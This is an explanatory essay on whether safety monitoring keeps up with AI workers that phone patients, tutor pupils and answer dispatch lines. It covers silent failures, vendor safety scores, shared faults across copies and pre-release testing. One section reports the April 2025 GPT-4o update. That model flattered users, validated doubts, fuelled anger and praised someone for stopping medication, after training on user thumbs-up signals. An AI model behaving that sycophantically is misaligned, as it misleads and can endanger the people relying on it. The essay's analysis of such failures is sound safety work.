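# Whether safety monitoring keeps up with the mass deployment of AI workers in medicine, teaching and emergency services

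## What AI workers do in medicine, teaching and emergency services

Hospitals, schools and emergency dispatch centres have begun to give AI systems some of the conversations that their staff used to hold. These systems phone patients after operations, take pupils through maths exercises, and answer residents who want to report a noisy party. An AI worker is an AI system that does what a trained person would otherwise do with or for a patient, pupil or caller. Much of the AI already in hospitals instead produces output for a professional, who decides what to do with it. *AI's Rapid Rise in Medicine Sparks a Call for Guardrails* (Handler, 2025) describes systems that scan X-rays for signs of pneumonia, watch vital signs for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or draft doctors' notes.

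Three invented cases show the difference between an AI worker and an advising tool. Ten days after a woman's knee replacement, an AI worker phones her, asks about her pain, her wound and any fever, writes a summary into her hospital record and closes the case. A nurse used to make that call, and an advising tool would only put questions on the nurse's screen while the nurse talked. When a twelve-year-old stuck on ¾ + ⅙ types a wrong answer, an AI tutor asks which denominator the two fractions could share. An advising tool would send that hint to the teacher, who would decide whether to use it. When a man calls a dispatch centre's non-emergency line because a parked car is blocking his drive, an AI worker takes the number plate and address, files the report and texts him a reference number. An advising tool would transcribe the call and suggest a category to the person who answered it.

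The same model could do either job in each of these cases, depending on whether a trained person sees its output and can change it before it reaches the patient, pupil or caller. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 165 pupils in UK secondary schools that falls just on the advising side. LearnLM, a language model that Google tuned for teaching, wrote messages for an online maths chat, but human tutors, 17 in all, checked each message before it was sent and could approve, edit or replace it. They approved more than 76% with no change or a change of one or two characters. If a school dropped the approval step because of that figure, LearnLM would become an AI worker without any change to the model. Pupils would then receive, uncorrected, the kind of message that the tutors had thought worth altering, which made up somewhat under a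 quarter of the total.

Product names don't reliably show which systems are AI workers. Hippocratic AI, a US company whose AI callers phone patients on behalf of hospitals, also sells a "Nurse Copilot", which a nurse starts from the patient's record. *Healthcare's Age of Abundance*, a promotional paper by Becker's Healthcare and Hippocratic AI, contrasts the Copilot with the company's autonomous callers. But the Copilot is also an AI worker, because once the nurse has started it, it holds the admission or discharge conversation with the patient by itself.

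### How a language model becomes a worker

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a text plausibly. On its own it only produces text, so it cannot open a patient's file or dial a number. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a manual for engineers, describes what developers add to the model, including instructions and tools. OpenAI advises developers to base the instructions on the organisation's existing documents, such as operating procedures and support scripts. The tools are functions in other software that let the model look up data or take actions, such as updating a record or sending a message.

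The call in the knee case would work roughly as follows. Speech-recognition software turns the patient's words into text. The model receives that text, its instructions and the parts of the record it may see. It then produces either a sentence for the voice software to speak or a request to use a tool, for example to look up the date of the operation. The surrounding software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the call reaches an end point the developer specified. Separate filters, which developers call guardrails, can block an input or an output.

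The last piece is escalation, which means handing a contact from the AI worker to a person. OpenAI recommends it when the system has failed too many times at the same step, such as working out what the caller wants, and when the next action is sensitive or hard to undo. In spring 2026 the Willamette Valley Communications Center, a dispatch centre in Oregon, was testing an assistant called Ava on six non-emergency lines. Brian Carrara of Salem Fire, which runs the centre, described three of Ava's escalation rules in Norcross's interview *Have a non-emergency?* (2026). A caller who says "dispatcher" three times gets a live person, the sound of a gunshot transfers the call at once, and Ava also transfers a call when the system doesn't "feel like it can handle it". The third rule is much weaker than the other two because it works only if the system detects that something has gone wrong, so it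 does not help when Ava misunderstands a caller without detecting the mistake.

Dispatch centres mostly present these systems as a way to protect the emergency number. Benton County Emergency Services, in Washington state, told residents in *Aurelian Call Assistant* that the system, due to launch in January 2026, would not be used on 911 calls and that staff would review its call summaries. New Orleans may have gone further. An early version of Tyler's (2026) news story, *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls*, reported that the city was testing an AI agent for surges of 911 calls about a single incident. The agent asks callers whether they are calling about that incident, gives information to those who are, and passes everyone else to a human. The city's communication district maintains that the AI will not handle emergency calls, but in this account the AI decides which callers need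 a dispatcher, based on one question.

### Failure, harm and silence

AI work is best measured in contacts rather than staff numbers, since one system can hold thousands of conversations at once. A contact is one call, chat, prescription decision or lesson handled by an AI worker. A failure is an output or omission that falls short of what the task requires, whether or not anyone is hurt. Harm is an injury or loss to a person that a failure caused or helped to cause.

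Medicine has long distinguished failure from harm. AHRQ PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a US government primer, uses "adverse event" only for an injury caused by medical management rather than by the disease. IHI's *Patient Safety Definitions* classifies as an incident a case in which a nurse hands a patient the wrong medicine and the patient notices, refuses it and is unharmed.

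The woman with the new knee might mention that her calf is swollen, and the AI worker might record "normal soreness" and close the case. A swollen calf after surgery can mean a blood clot, so the call has already failed, whatever the cause of the swelling. If it is only bruising, the swelling goes down within days and the failure harms nobody. If it is a clot, she may collapse a week later and end up in the emergency department of another hospital. The doctors there treat the clot but have no reason to ask about an automated call, and the hospital that ordered the call hears nothing, so nobody connects the harm with the AI worker. Both cases are silent failures, which produce no complaint, alarm or record at the time they happen.

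Dora, an automated caller made by the British company Ufonia, phones patients three weeks after cataract surgery. It matches what a patient says against sets of expressions with the same meaning, and is not a language model. *Evaluation of Routine Clinical Deployment of an Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Assistant* (Higham, Sideri and colleagues) covers its first seven months at each of two NHS trusts. Dora completed 1,213 calls, and the service labelled 767 of them "no concerns". Four of those 767 patients needed an unexpected change of treatment within two weeks. One had a fragment of lens left in the eye. Dora had flagged that call, but a human checker at Ufonia changed the label to "no concerns". All four patients had reported good vision, so some of the calls may have contained no sign of a problem.

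Four in 767 is a low rate, but it is a minimum, because the study relied on patients returning to the hospital that had operated on them. Higham and colleagues, several of whom work for Ufonia, acknowledge that people who sought care elsewhere may be missing. Hippocratic AI's claim of more than 180 million patient interactions with no event of severe harm or death calls for even more caution, because its promotional paper does not describe how the company looked for such events.

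Nobody knows how common silent failures are. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified 36 publicly documented failures of AI systems in many fields and judged 53% of them silent, meaning that they surfaced only weeks or months later, through an audit, a user's complaint or a manual review. That definition is a little different from the one above, and the evidence is thin because it comes from one independent researcher and a small sample. A more serious problem is that the sample was drawn from court papers, regulatory filings and published post-mortems, so it excludes failures that never came to light.

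Monitoring is the attempt to find failures once a system is in use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, define it broadly, as any kind of measurement, continuous or not, after a system has gone into at least partial operation. They sort it into six categories:

- functionality (whether the system still works as intended)
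- operations (whether the service stays up)
- human factors
- security
- compliance with rules
- large-scale effects on people

A hospital can do well on some of these and badly on others. Operational monitoring, such as a dashboard that tracks connected calls and outages, would have shown no problem on the day the swollen calf was recorded as soreness.

Rao and colleagues argue that tests before release cannot replace monitoring, because they take place in controlled conditions and the same model can respond differently to the same input. But monitoring also has gaps. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) points out that in hospitals, the statistics that track a model can show that its overall performance has shifted but rarely explain why a particular case went wrong, and that ordinary patient-safety reports record the harm but seldom preserve the system's inputs, outputs or version. An investigator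 may therefore have a report of an injured patient and a chart of the model's average accuracy, but no way to connect them.

### Why services adopt AI workers

The main reason is a lack of people. The World Health Organization's *Health workforce strategy & global governance processes* projects a shortage of 11 million health workers by 2030, up from the 10 million the organization estimated in 2022. Countries must also recruit more than 44 million teachers by 2030, according to a UN group cited in Sparks's *The United Nations Says Teacher Shortages Are a Global Problem* (2025). In a 2025 survey reported by the trade site EMS1, 74% of US dispatch centres had open positions, down from 82% the year before. The survey came from a trade association and Carbyne, which supplies the system on trial in New Orleans.

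The Oregon centre takes around 500,000 calls a year and answers emergencies first, so when it was short of staff, other callers waited up to 25 minutes. Carrara hoped that Ava would handle at least 40% of the calls on its lines, and the centre reported that it was handling 60.7% after about a month. That figure measures how much work Ava took off the staff, not how many of those callers got the right answer.

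Cost is the other reason, and it matters most in teaching. The UK government's *EdTech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* says that private tutoring can cost a family hundreds or thousands of pounds a year. It estimates that AI tutors could benefit up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils annually, with national availability planned from 2027. Low cost also allows contact that staff would never have had time to make. Cincinnati Children's, a US hospital, used to complete fewer than 2% of its health-risk calls to Spanish-speaking families. Its strategy officer told Hippocratic AI's summit that the share rose to over 40% once an AI agent made the calls.

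All of this is enough to explain adoption, but it also makes monitoring harder, because the nurses and dispatchers who could listen to an AI worker's calls are in short supply too. Rao and colleagues found that practitioners named rapid scaling and hiring suitable staff among the obstacles.

### What "outpaces" can mean

Many people in medicine worry that safety monitoring is falling behind the deployment of AI workers. Handler reports that Robert Califf, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration, said in a 2025 report by more than sixty experts that no American health system could validate an AI algorithm once it was in use. The question is whether hospitals, schools and dispatch centres hand contacts with patients, students and callers to AI workers faster than anyone can find and stop the failures. People who answer yes may mean that contacts grow faster than checks, that failures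 are discovered too late, or that AI workers harm more people than their benefit justifies. These are separate claims, and evidence for one often does not support another.

In a hypothetical hospital, an AI worker makes 1,000 calls a month, and nurses review 100 of them at random. A year later it makes 20,000 and the nurses review 400, so the reviewed share has fallen from 10% to 2%. Suppose an update then spoils one call in every hundred, and nurses recognise every spoiled call they hear. They can expect to find the fault after about a week, compared with about a month when they reviewed 100 calls. But in that week it will have spoiled around 50 calls, whereas in the smaller service it would have spoiled around 10 before they found it.

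Failures can also be discovered too late even when checks keep pace with deployment. A school could read every transcript from its AI maths tutor and find patient, correct explanations, while the pupils were learning to wait for the next hint. The school would discover this only when the pupils later took an exam without the tutor.

Whether the benefit justifies the harm also depends on what would have happened without the AI worker. For a family in Cincinnati that would otherwise have received no call, an AI caller that makes some mistakes and is barely monitored may still be a clear gain. A dispatch centre that listens to every call live could still leave callers worse off if a person would have answered them within a minute and made fewer errors. Data about the AI worker alone can't settle this. Someone also has to know how patients, pupils and callers fare with a nurse, with a long wait,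 or with nothing, and then judge how much harm to some of them is acceptable for the sake of the rest.

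## How AI workers are produced in large numbers, and why copies fail together

Whether contacts outgrow the checks on them depends first on how fast a service can add AI workers. Adding nurses is slow because a registered nurse in the United States studies for two to four years and has to pass a licensing exam. A hospital then has to recruit each nurse, teach them its own procedures and pay them for every hour on the phone. At a summit described by Becker's Healthcare and Hippocratic AI, Mark Kandrysawtz, chief innovation officer of the Pennsylvania hospital group WellSpan Health, put the state's shortage at 20,000 nurses. No hospital could hire enough nurses to end a shortage like that within a year.

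### How one AI worker becomes thousands

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters, plus the software that runs it. Training sets these numbers once, at great cost. A company can then add capacity by loading the same file onto another server, and the new copy can immediately do everything the first one could. Each server handles many conversations at once, which share the same parameters and need separate memory only for what the caller and the AI worker have said so far. A thousand AI workers may therefore run from copies of one file on a modest number of servers.

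The cost of one more call is then mostly the cost of computing. *200 Million Patient Interactions Later* (Muppalla, 2026), a talk by Hippocratic AI's head of AI engineering, describes 31 models working on every call, one that talks and 30 specialists that handle matters such as medicines and laboratory results. The company keeps cutting the computing cost, for example by running the models on 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. Press coverage in 2024 put the price of its AI workers at about $9 an hour, compared with median pay of about $45 an hour for registered nurses that year, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

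Copying also allows surges that an employer would struggle to staff. NVIDIA, which has invested in Hippocratic AI, reports in its case study *Hippocratic AI Brings Empathy Inference to Modern Healthcare* that the company's system contacted 100,000 patients in one day during a hurricane in Florida. A nurse making ten calls an hour would call 80 patients in eight hours, so the same outreach would have taken 1,250 nurses. NVIDIA does not say how many patients answered.

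Creating a new role for an AI worker takes little more work than making another copy. An AI worker that checks wounds differs from one that books mammograms mainly in its instructions and the tools it may use, so a developer can start from an existing role and change the script. NVIDIA describes an online store where a clinician who can't program can build a new agent in just under 30 minutes. Hippocratic AI then verifies the clinician's licence, tests the agent and has nurses and physicians review it. The store opened with more than 300 agents in 25 medical specialties.

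Other AI workers reach hospitals through software that the hospitals already own. Epic, a US company, sells the electronic record systems that many hospitals use. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* reports that the company offers 120 ready-made AI features and a platform where health systems can adapt them or build their own agents. An Epic spokesperson said that 85% of customers already use its generative AI, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*. That figure overstates the spread of AI workers, because it includes hospitals whose doctors use Epic's AI only to summarise records.

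Epic's conversational assistant for patients is at a much earlier stage. According to HIT Consultant (2026), Sutter Health, in California, was the first health system to go live with Ask Emmie, which answers patients inside Epic's MyChart app. Epic can make such a feature available to all its customers in one release, but hospitals still choose when to start using it. Epic is also trying to speed up that step through Launchpad, a programme described in Becker's Hospital Review's *‘This isn’t just hype’*, in which groups of health systems quickly roll out new AI features together. Penn Medicine took part alongside seven others.

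Updates spread in the same way. Once a developer replaces the model on its servers, every later call runs on the new version. The effects can be large. In *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, a paper by Hippocratic AI staff, Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026) report that in June 2025 the company's AI workers escalated 3.4% of the calls that patients answered to a person, either at once or for review within 24 hours. By August, with a new version, the figure was 0.77%, or about 2,600 fewer escalations per 100,000 answered calls.

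Mukherjee and colleagues consider this an improvement because unnecessary escalations take up nurses' time, and they also report fewer wrong escalation decisions. But if the new version had escalated too rarely, it would have done so for patients at every hospital that used it. Nurses respond less uniformly when a hospital asks them to escalate less often. Some change their habits at once, some change slowly, and some ignore the new rule because they think it is dangerous.

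Some of the work can still expand only as fast as people can do it. Someone has to connect the system to a hospital's records and phone lines, agree the scripts with its clinicians, and take the calls that the AI worker hands over. Even at an escalation rate of 0.77%, staff would have to take 7,700 of every million answered calls. Hippocratic AI is now putting a team of its own clinicians and engineers on WellSpan's campus, partly to move programmes from pilot to full deployment faster, according to WellSpan Health's *WellSpan expands Hippocratic AI partnership to enhance operations and patient experience* (2026).

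### What Hippocratic AI's figures count

Hippocratic AI publishes the largest figures for AI workers in medicine. In January 2025 it announced that its agents had completed "hundreds of thousands of calls". Two months later, its *Polaris 3.0 Safety Constellation Architecture* gave a total of more than 1.85 million patient calls. By November 2025 the figure was over 115 million "clinical patient interactions", according to Hippocratic AI (2025), which is 62 times as many in under eight months.

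Some of this growth may come from the change of unit. The early figures are for calls and the later ones are for interactions, which the company does not define in any of these announcements. The version released in March 2025 enabled the AI callers to leave voicemails and send text messages. If Hippocratic AI counts a voicemail or a text as an interaction, the total could rise steeply without a similar rise in the number of patients who talked to an AI worker.

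The totals also conflict. Mukherjee and colleagues' paper, dated 1 April 2026, still gives 115 million, the number from the previous November. A press release by Hippocratic AI (2026) gave more than 180 million two weeks later, so the paper probably used an old count. In August, one page of the company's website gave more than 200 million, while a press release by Hippocratic AI (2026) that month gave more than 250 million. By mid-November, the company's home page showed over 323 million.

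The numbers differ in meaning as well as size. Muppalla calls the same 200 million both "conversations" and "interactions", and the written version of his talk includes a warning not to take them as completed calls. Pennic (2026) presents the 323 million as patient conversations in the trade-press article *Hippocratic AI Unveils Polaris 6 Ultra to Deliver Real-Time Bedside Intuition*.

One mammogram campaign at WellSpan shows how much the count depends on the definition. The AI worker tried to give normal results to 11,000 patients. It reached 5,019 of them and had a full conversation with 2,734. A company could truthfully report any of these numbers as the size of the campaign, and the largest is four times the smallest. At Advocate Health, a hospital group in seven US states, only 17% of outreach calls got through, even after an improvement. If full conversations made up the same share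 of the 323 million as they did of the mammogram campaign, there would be about 80 million conversations with patients. That is still a very large number, but nobody outside the company can check it.

The definition also matters for safety claims. The company's safety score of 99.9% is based on "more than 10 million real patient calls", less than a tenth of the 115 million interactions reported in the same paper. Elsewhere the paper applies the score to all connected calls. Unless the score covers only some versions of the system, roughly one interaction in eleven would have been a call that somebody answered. If the rest were unanswered calls and voicemails, it is reasonable to leave them out of a score for medical advice. Leaving out text messages would be harder to justify, because a text with the wrong preparation instructions can do as much damage as a call.

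Hippocratic AI's home page lists more than 1,000 agents, including one for discharge calls after joint replacement, one for pernicious anaemia and one for flood warnings, but it lists only a little over 300 clinical use cases as live. Most of the catalogue therefore consists of roles that the company has designed and could start quickly, but that are not in use with patients now.

### Two million conversations at WellSpan

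The figures from a single hospital group are easier to interpret. WellSpan Health's agent, Ana, held nearly 2 million conversations with patients between September 2024 and September 2025, or about 150,000 a month, according to Mukherjee and colleagues. A later presentation offered by AMGA, an association of US medical groups, *"Ana" in Action*, put the total at 2.7 million calls. In July 2026 WellSpan reported more than 160,000 calls and 7,000 hours of conversation a month. All of these figures come from WellSpan or Hippocratic AI, in which WellSpan is an investor.

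On the July figures, an average call lasts a little over two and a half minutes. Many of Ana's calls are simple. In WellSpan's primary care call centres, Ana first handled questions about opening hours, directions and parking, and later booked appointments. Staff shortages had limited these call centres to half of WellSpan's practices, and with Ana they covered all of them. Ana spent about 850 hours a week on the phone there, which Mukherjee and colleagues equate with the work of 28 full-time staff. At the same rate, 7,000 hours a month would be the work of about 53.

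With enough money and a few years, WellSpan could have hired 53 people, which is not a huge workforce for a hospital group. The change in the agent's tasks is more important. WellSpan plans to use Ana for follow-up after discharge and for regular check-ins with chronically ill patients, and will try out voice AI that helps clinicians with triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care). Misunderstanding a patient who has just left hospital can have much worse results than making someone late with wrong parking directions, but both calls count equally in a total.

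### Chatbots that no hospital ordered

Consumer chatbots reach far more people than any hospital's AI callers. Press figures for ChatGPT's health use disagree, but OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people ask the chatbot health and wellness questions each week, based on the company's own analysis of conversations with identifying details removed. By comparison, Hippocratic AI's 323 million interactions cover its whole history.

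Only some of these 230 million people are using ChatGPT as an AI worker, and OpenAI's figure doesn't separate them from the rest. Someone who asks it for a low-salt recipe would otherwise have looked in a cookbook, while someone who asks whether to worry about a swollen calf after surgery might otherwise have phoned a nurse or asked nobody.

The main difference for monitoring is that no hospital is involved in the conversation. WellSpan knows which patients Ana has called and could look up later whether they came back to one of its emergency departments. OpenAI has the text of the conversation but usually doesn't learn what happened to the person afterwards.

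### Why copies fail together

A shared fault is one that every copy of a system has because all copies run the same model, instructions or update. The copies then tend to make the same mistake with the same kind of patient, wherever the patient is. Nurses also make mistakes, but different nurses make different ones. One forgets to ask about fever, another mishears the name of a drug, and a third makes an error from tiredness at the end of a night shift.

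Shared faults can change the pattern of harm even if the average number of failures stays the same. Suppose a phone service for patients takes 1,000 calls a day, and each call has a 1% chance of going wrong. If the errors are independent, about ten calls go wrong each day, and on most days the number is between 4 and 16. Now suppose the service uses copies of one AI worker that makes no mistakes on 99 days out of 100, but on the hundredth day a faulty update spoils all 1,000 calls. The average is still ten a day, but a manager who looked at any ordinary week would conclude that the AI worker was perfect.

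Real systems fall between these two extremes, because copies of one model do not always answer alike and most faults affect only some callers. Mukherjee and colleagues describe how speech-recognition software can turn the Spanish "sí" into the English letter "C". A fault like that could affect Spanish speakers at every hospital that uses the software without affecting English speakers. A small hospital might see one such call in a month and take it for an isolated error. The vendor has the calls from all its customers, so it can notice the pattern much more easily.

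Hippocratic AI tries to guard against shared faults by having its models check one another. Muppalla considers a single model an unacceptable single point of failure, which is why 30 specialist models accompany the one that talks. This should catch many errors, for example when the talking model misremembers a maximum dose and the medication specialist does not. But the specialists can't easily correct a mistake made before the input reaches them. If the speech software passes on the wrong word, all 31 models receive it. When Mukherjee and colleagues looked at calls in which the system had filled in a form wrongly, they traced 60% of them to speech recognition or the software that coordinates the models, and 40% to the form-filling model itself.

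### Algorithmic monoculture

The theory behind this worry concerns algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations rely on the same algorithm for their decisions. The name comes from farming, where a disease that kills one plant in a field of identical plants can kill them all. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021) that a monoculture can make decisions worse even if no disaster happens and the algorithm is better than the people it replaces.

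Kleinberg and Raghavan's model has two firms that each want to hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own human evaluator, who makes errors independently of the other firm's evaluator, or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms then choose in random order. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to hire the next person on the same list, which contains the same errors. If it used its own evaluator, it would get an independent ranking of the remaining applicants. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that in some cases each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet the two firms together hire weaker employees than if both had used human evaluators.

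This result does not carry over directly to hospitals, since they aren't competing for one best patient, but a second opinion that is independent of the first is valuable there too. The woman with the new knee whose swollen calf was recorded as "normal soreness" might ring the hospital two days later because the leg still hurts. A nurse who picked up would hear the story for the first time and might send her for a scan. If the same AI worker answers the hospital's phones, as WellSpan intends for Ana, the patient may describe her leg in the same words and be misunderstood in the same way. The record of the first call could make this more likely, because it already contains an innocent explanation.

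In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues studied how often the same individual gets a bad result from every system he or she meets. Their measure compares the observed rate of such total failures with the rate expected by chance. Suppose three hospitals each use an AI worker that misunderstands 5% of patients. If the failures are independent, one patient in 8,000 will be misunderstood by all three. If the three systems fail on exactly the same people, it will be one in 20, which is 400 times as many.

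When Bommasani and colleagues tested this on datasets used to study fairness, they found that systems trained on the same data failed on the same people more often than chance would predict. Results for systems built on the same general-purpose model were mixed, and depended heavily on how developers had adapted the model to the task. Hospitals that buy from different vendors to avoid shared faults may therefore still get products built on the same model, and they can't tell from the shared model alone whether those products will fail together. The experiments support the mechanism, but they used image and text classification rather than conversations with patients, so they don't show how strong it is in medicine.

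### One correction for every copy

The standard reply to the monoculture argument is that a shared fault can also be repaired everywhere at once. Background noise from televisions used to disrupt Hippocratic AI's calls, and the company reports that a filter cut the failure rate from 25% to under 2%. According to Pennic, a later version of the company's speech software reduced misheard medications and symptoms from 1.19 to 0.20 per 100 calls, in a set of 2,778 calls that clinicians reviewed. At that rate, the update would prevent almost 1,000 such errors in every 100,000 calls, across all the company's customers and without any staff training.

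People also share faults, and theirs are much harder to correct. For decades, doctors and nurses in many countries advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, advice they had all learned from the same textbooks and from one another. In a 2005 review of the evidence on sleeping position and sudden infant death, Ruth Gilbert and colleagues found that studies available by 1970 already pointed to a higher risk of death. They estimated that earlier recognition might have saved more than 10,000 babies in the UK alone. Even after researchers understood the danger, it took public campaigns to change what millions of parents did.

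The reply is right that copying makes repair faster, but repair only starts once somebody has found the fault, and a quick update doesn't help the patients it has already affected. The time before discovery therefore matters much more with copied AI workers than with human staff. If a nurse misunderstands a certain complaint for a month, the mistake affects the patients on that nurse's list, while the same month-long mistake by an AI worker affects everyone with that complaint at every hospital that uses it.

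### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented shared fault appeared in ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model. The new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI said at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The BBC reported that in one reply shared online, ChatGPT told a person who had stopped taking their medication that it was proud of them.

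The fault came from how OpenAI had trained the update. Developers improve a model partly by rewarding it for good answers, and the reward can combine several signals. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, and the new signal weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes in the update had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together.

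Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran the model on sets of questions, checked it for dangerous answers, had experienced staff try it out, and gave it to a small share of users to see whether they preferred it. The scores were good and the users liked it. Some of the staff said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test that specifically measured sycophancy. The company released the update because of the good results, despite the staff's concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

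Users enjoyed being flattered and rated the model highly. Their approval was part of the fault, which should worry hospitals in particular. Hospitals and vendors often cite patient satisfaction as evidence that an AI caller works well, and Hippocratic AI reports an average rating of 8.95 out of 10. But a caller that reassured worried patients too easily might well get a higher rating than one that told them to go to an emergency department.

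OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday, after two days of watching user feedback and internal signals, it had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, less time than any hospital would need to retrain its staff.

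Most shared faults in medicine would probably take longer to find than ChatGPT's flattery did. The flattery was obvious to anyone who read it, and many of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users posted screenshots for others to compare. A patient who gets one automated call after an operation has no way of knowing that the system gave the same poor advice to someone in another state. Even with ChatGPT, it is not entirely clear when the problem began. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that weekend that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, which suggests that a milder form of the fault was present before 24 April.

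OpenAI then changed how it approves updates. It promised to treat behaviour problems, including unreliability and deception, as reasons to block a release even when the scores are good, and to give more weight to what its testers notice in conversation. It also added tests for sycophancy, promised to announce even small updates, and planned to have volunteers try new versions early. The volunteers may be of limited use in catching sycophancy, since users who tried the April update early had liked it.

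Later releases give some evidence that the new tests had an effect. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the share of sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts written to provoke them. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies other than suicide and self-harm to its standard tests for new models. OpenAI designed and ran all these tests itself.

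## How the performance of an AI worker is tracked

The faulty GPT-4o update did well in OpenAI's tests, and the company recognised the problem only after people had begun to use it. Vendors and hospitals can also look for failures by checking an AI worker during its calls, reviewing the calls afterwards, and finding out what later happened to the patients. Hippocratic AI has described its methods for most of these stages and claims a safety score of 99.9%.

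### Test calls before release

AI that reads scans is fairly easy to test on real cases. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at six Canadian institutions in which a new model must first run in "silent mode", analysing real patients' scans without showing doctors its output. Silent mode doesn't work for an AI worker that talks to patients, because what a patient says next depends on what the AI worker has just asked, so somebody has to play the patient in the test.

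Hippocratic AI has nurses and physicians test its AI worker. Mukherjee and colleagues report that 6,527 US clinicians (6,294 registered nurses and 233 physicians) took part in 306,965 test interactions, an average of about 47 each. The clinicians talked to the AI worker as a patient would and flagged anything that seemed unsafe. The company's own specially trained nurses then judged whether each concern was valid and how serious it was, and physicians decided the complex cases. The company's *Built For Trust* lists five possible grades for a response: correct, wrong but harmless, and wrong with a risk of minor harm, severe harm or death.

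In the three-tier review, the company's nurses and the physicians review only the concerns that the first clinician flagged, so they can dismiss a concern but can't add one that the first clinician overlooked. For example, if a clinician mentions a swollen calf and doesn't notice that the AI worker failed to follow it up, the call counts as correct.

The share of correct advice measured this way rose from about 80% in the earliest version to 99.58% in the last one tested (95% confidence interval 99.53% to 99.63%). The interval is narrow because the sample is large. It accounts for chance variation in the calls the clinicians made, but not for grading mistakes or for differences between clinicians acting as patients and real patients.

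The company's publications also give conflicting scores for earlier versions of the system, which it calls Polaris. A 2025 preprint, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, gives Polaris 1.0 a score of 96.79%, while Mukherjee and colleagues give it 93.23%. The error rate in the later paper is therefore more than twice as high. Regrading or a different set of calls could explain the change, but either would mean that the score depends heavily on the company's choices.

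A cheaper method is to have a language model play the patient. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, tested ten models on the same 1,200 scenarios, in which the models could book appointments and manage prescriptions in a simulated clinic. A panel of AI models scored each conversation on 102 criteria. The pass rate for triage ranged from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for the strongest. Many models carried out an administrative request without first asking about symptoms.

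The best models in the Amazon study failed on clinical safety and the accuracy of their actions in 1% to 3% of cases, at least ten times the error rate that Hippocratic AI claims. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the systems, tasks and grading differ. But the Amazon criteria show how much an error rate depends on what counts as a failure. For example, an AI worker that books the right appointment without asking why the patient wants it may delay urgent treatment without giving any wrong advice.

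### Where the 99.9% comes from

For Hippocratic AI's Polaris 4.0, Mukherjee and colleagues report 99.90% correct advice, 0.10% wrong but harmless advice, and no harmful advice. They apply these figures to all connected calls and say their clinical error rates come from audits of live patient calls. The company's home page, *Safest Clinical Voice AI for Healthcare*, gives the same 99.90% for Polaris 6.0 but attributes it to more than 775,000 test calls. It is therefore unclear whether the company's score is based on calls with real patients or with clinicians pretending to be patients.

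Clinicians are unlikely to have graded all 10 million real calls that the company cites for its score. At the average length of WellSpan's calls, listening to them would take more than 400,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for over 200 nurses. The score probably rests on a sample, automated grading or both. *Built For Trust* also says that over 200 million live interactions confirm the results of the test calls, but it does not explain how the company compared them.

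Mukherjee and colleagues also compare Polaris with human clinicians, who gave correct advice 81.16% of the time. According to a footnote, US licensed physicians and nurses made the assessment. To interpret the figure, a hospital would also need to know how many clinicians were assessed, whether they had the patient's record in front of them, and whether the graders knew which answers came from a person. Of the clinicians' answers, 14.72% contained errors classed as harmless, and another 4.12% carried a risk of minor harm. The clinicians scored zero for severe harm and death, as did Polaris 4.0, so the comparison gives no evidence that the AI worker is less likely to make the most serious mistakes.

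The graders also had ties to the company. Hippocratic AI's chief executive, Munjal Shah, spoke of "hiring" the clinicians who made the test calls, and the nurses who reviewed their concerns worked inside the company. The external validation section of Mukherjee and colleagues' paper describes deployments at the company's own customers and cites no independent audit. For an independent check, people the company does not pay would have to draw a random sample of patient calls, grade them and publish the results.

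### Checks during the call

Even if an AI worker is highly accurate at each step, many of its calls can contain errors. In *Engineering 99.9% Accuracy in Healthcare Voice AI* (Parikh, 2026), Hippocratic AI's chief product officer says that every part of the reasoning in every turn of a call needs an accuracy "somewhere north of 99%". If an AI worker got exactly 99% of its turns right and the errors were independent, only 82% of 20-turn calls would be free of errors. The company's specialist models are meant to catch such errors before they reach the patient. Some guide the main model as it talks, and others make it pause and verify something before it takes a sensitive action.

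These checks are most reliable when the system can compare its work with an independent record. After the AI worker books an appointment, a separate program checks that the booking exists in the hospital's scheduling system and can fix any mismatch during the call. Mukherjee and colleagues report that the full system made booking errors 0.1% of the time, compared with 13.7% for the main model alone. No database can confirm that a patient's swollen calf is harmless, so the system can only compare one model's judgement with another's.

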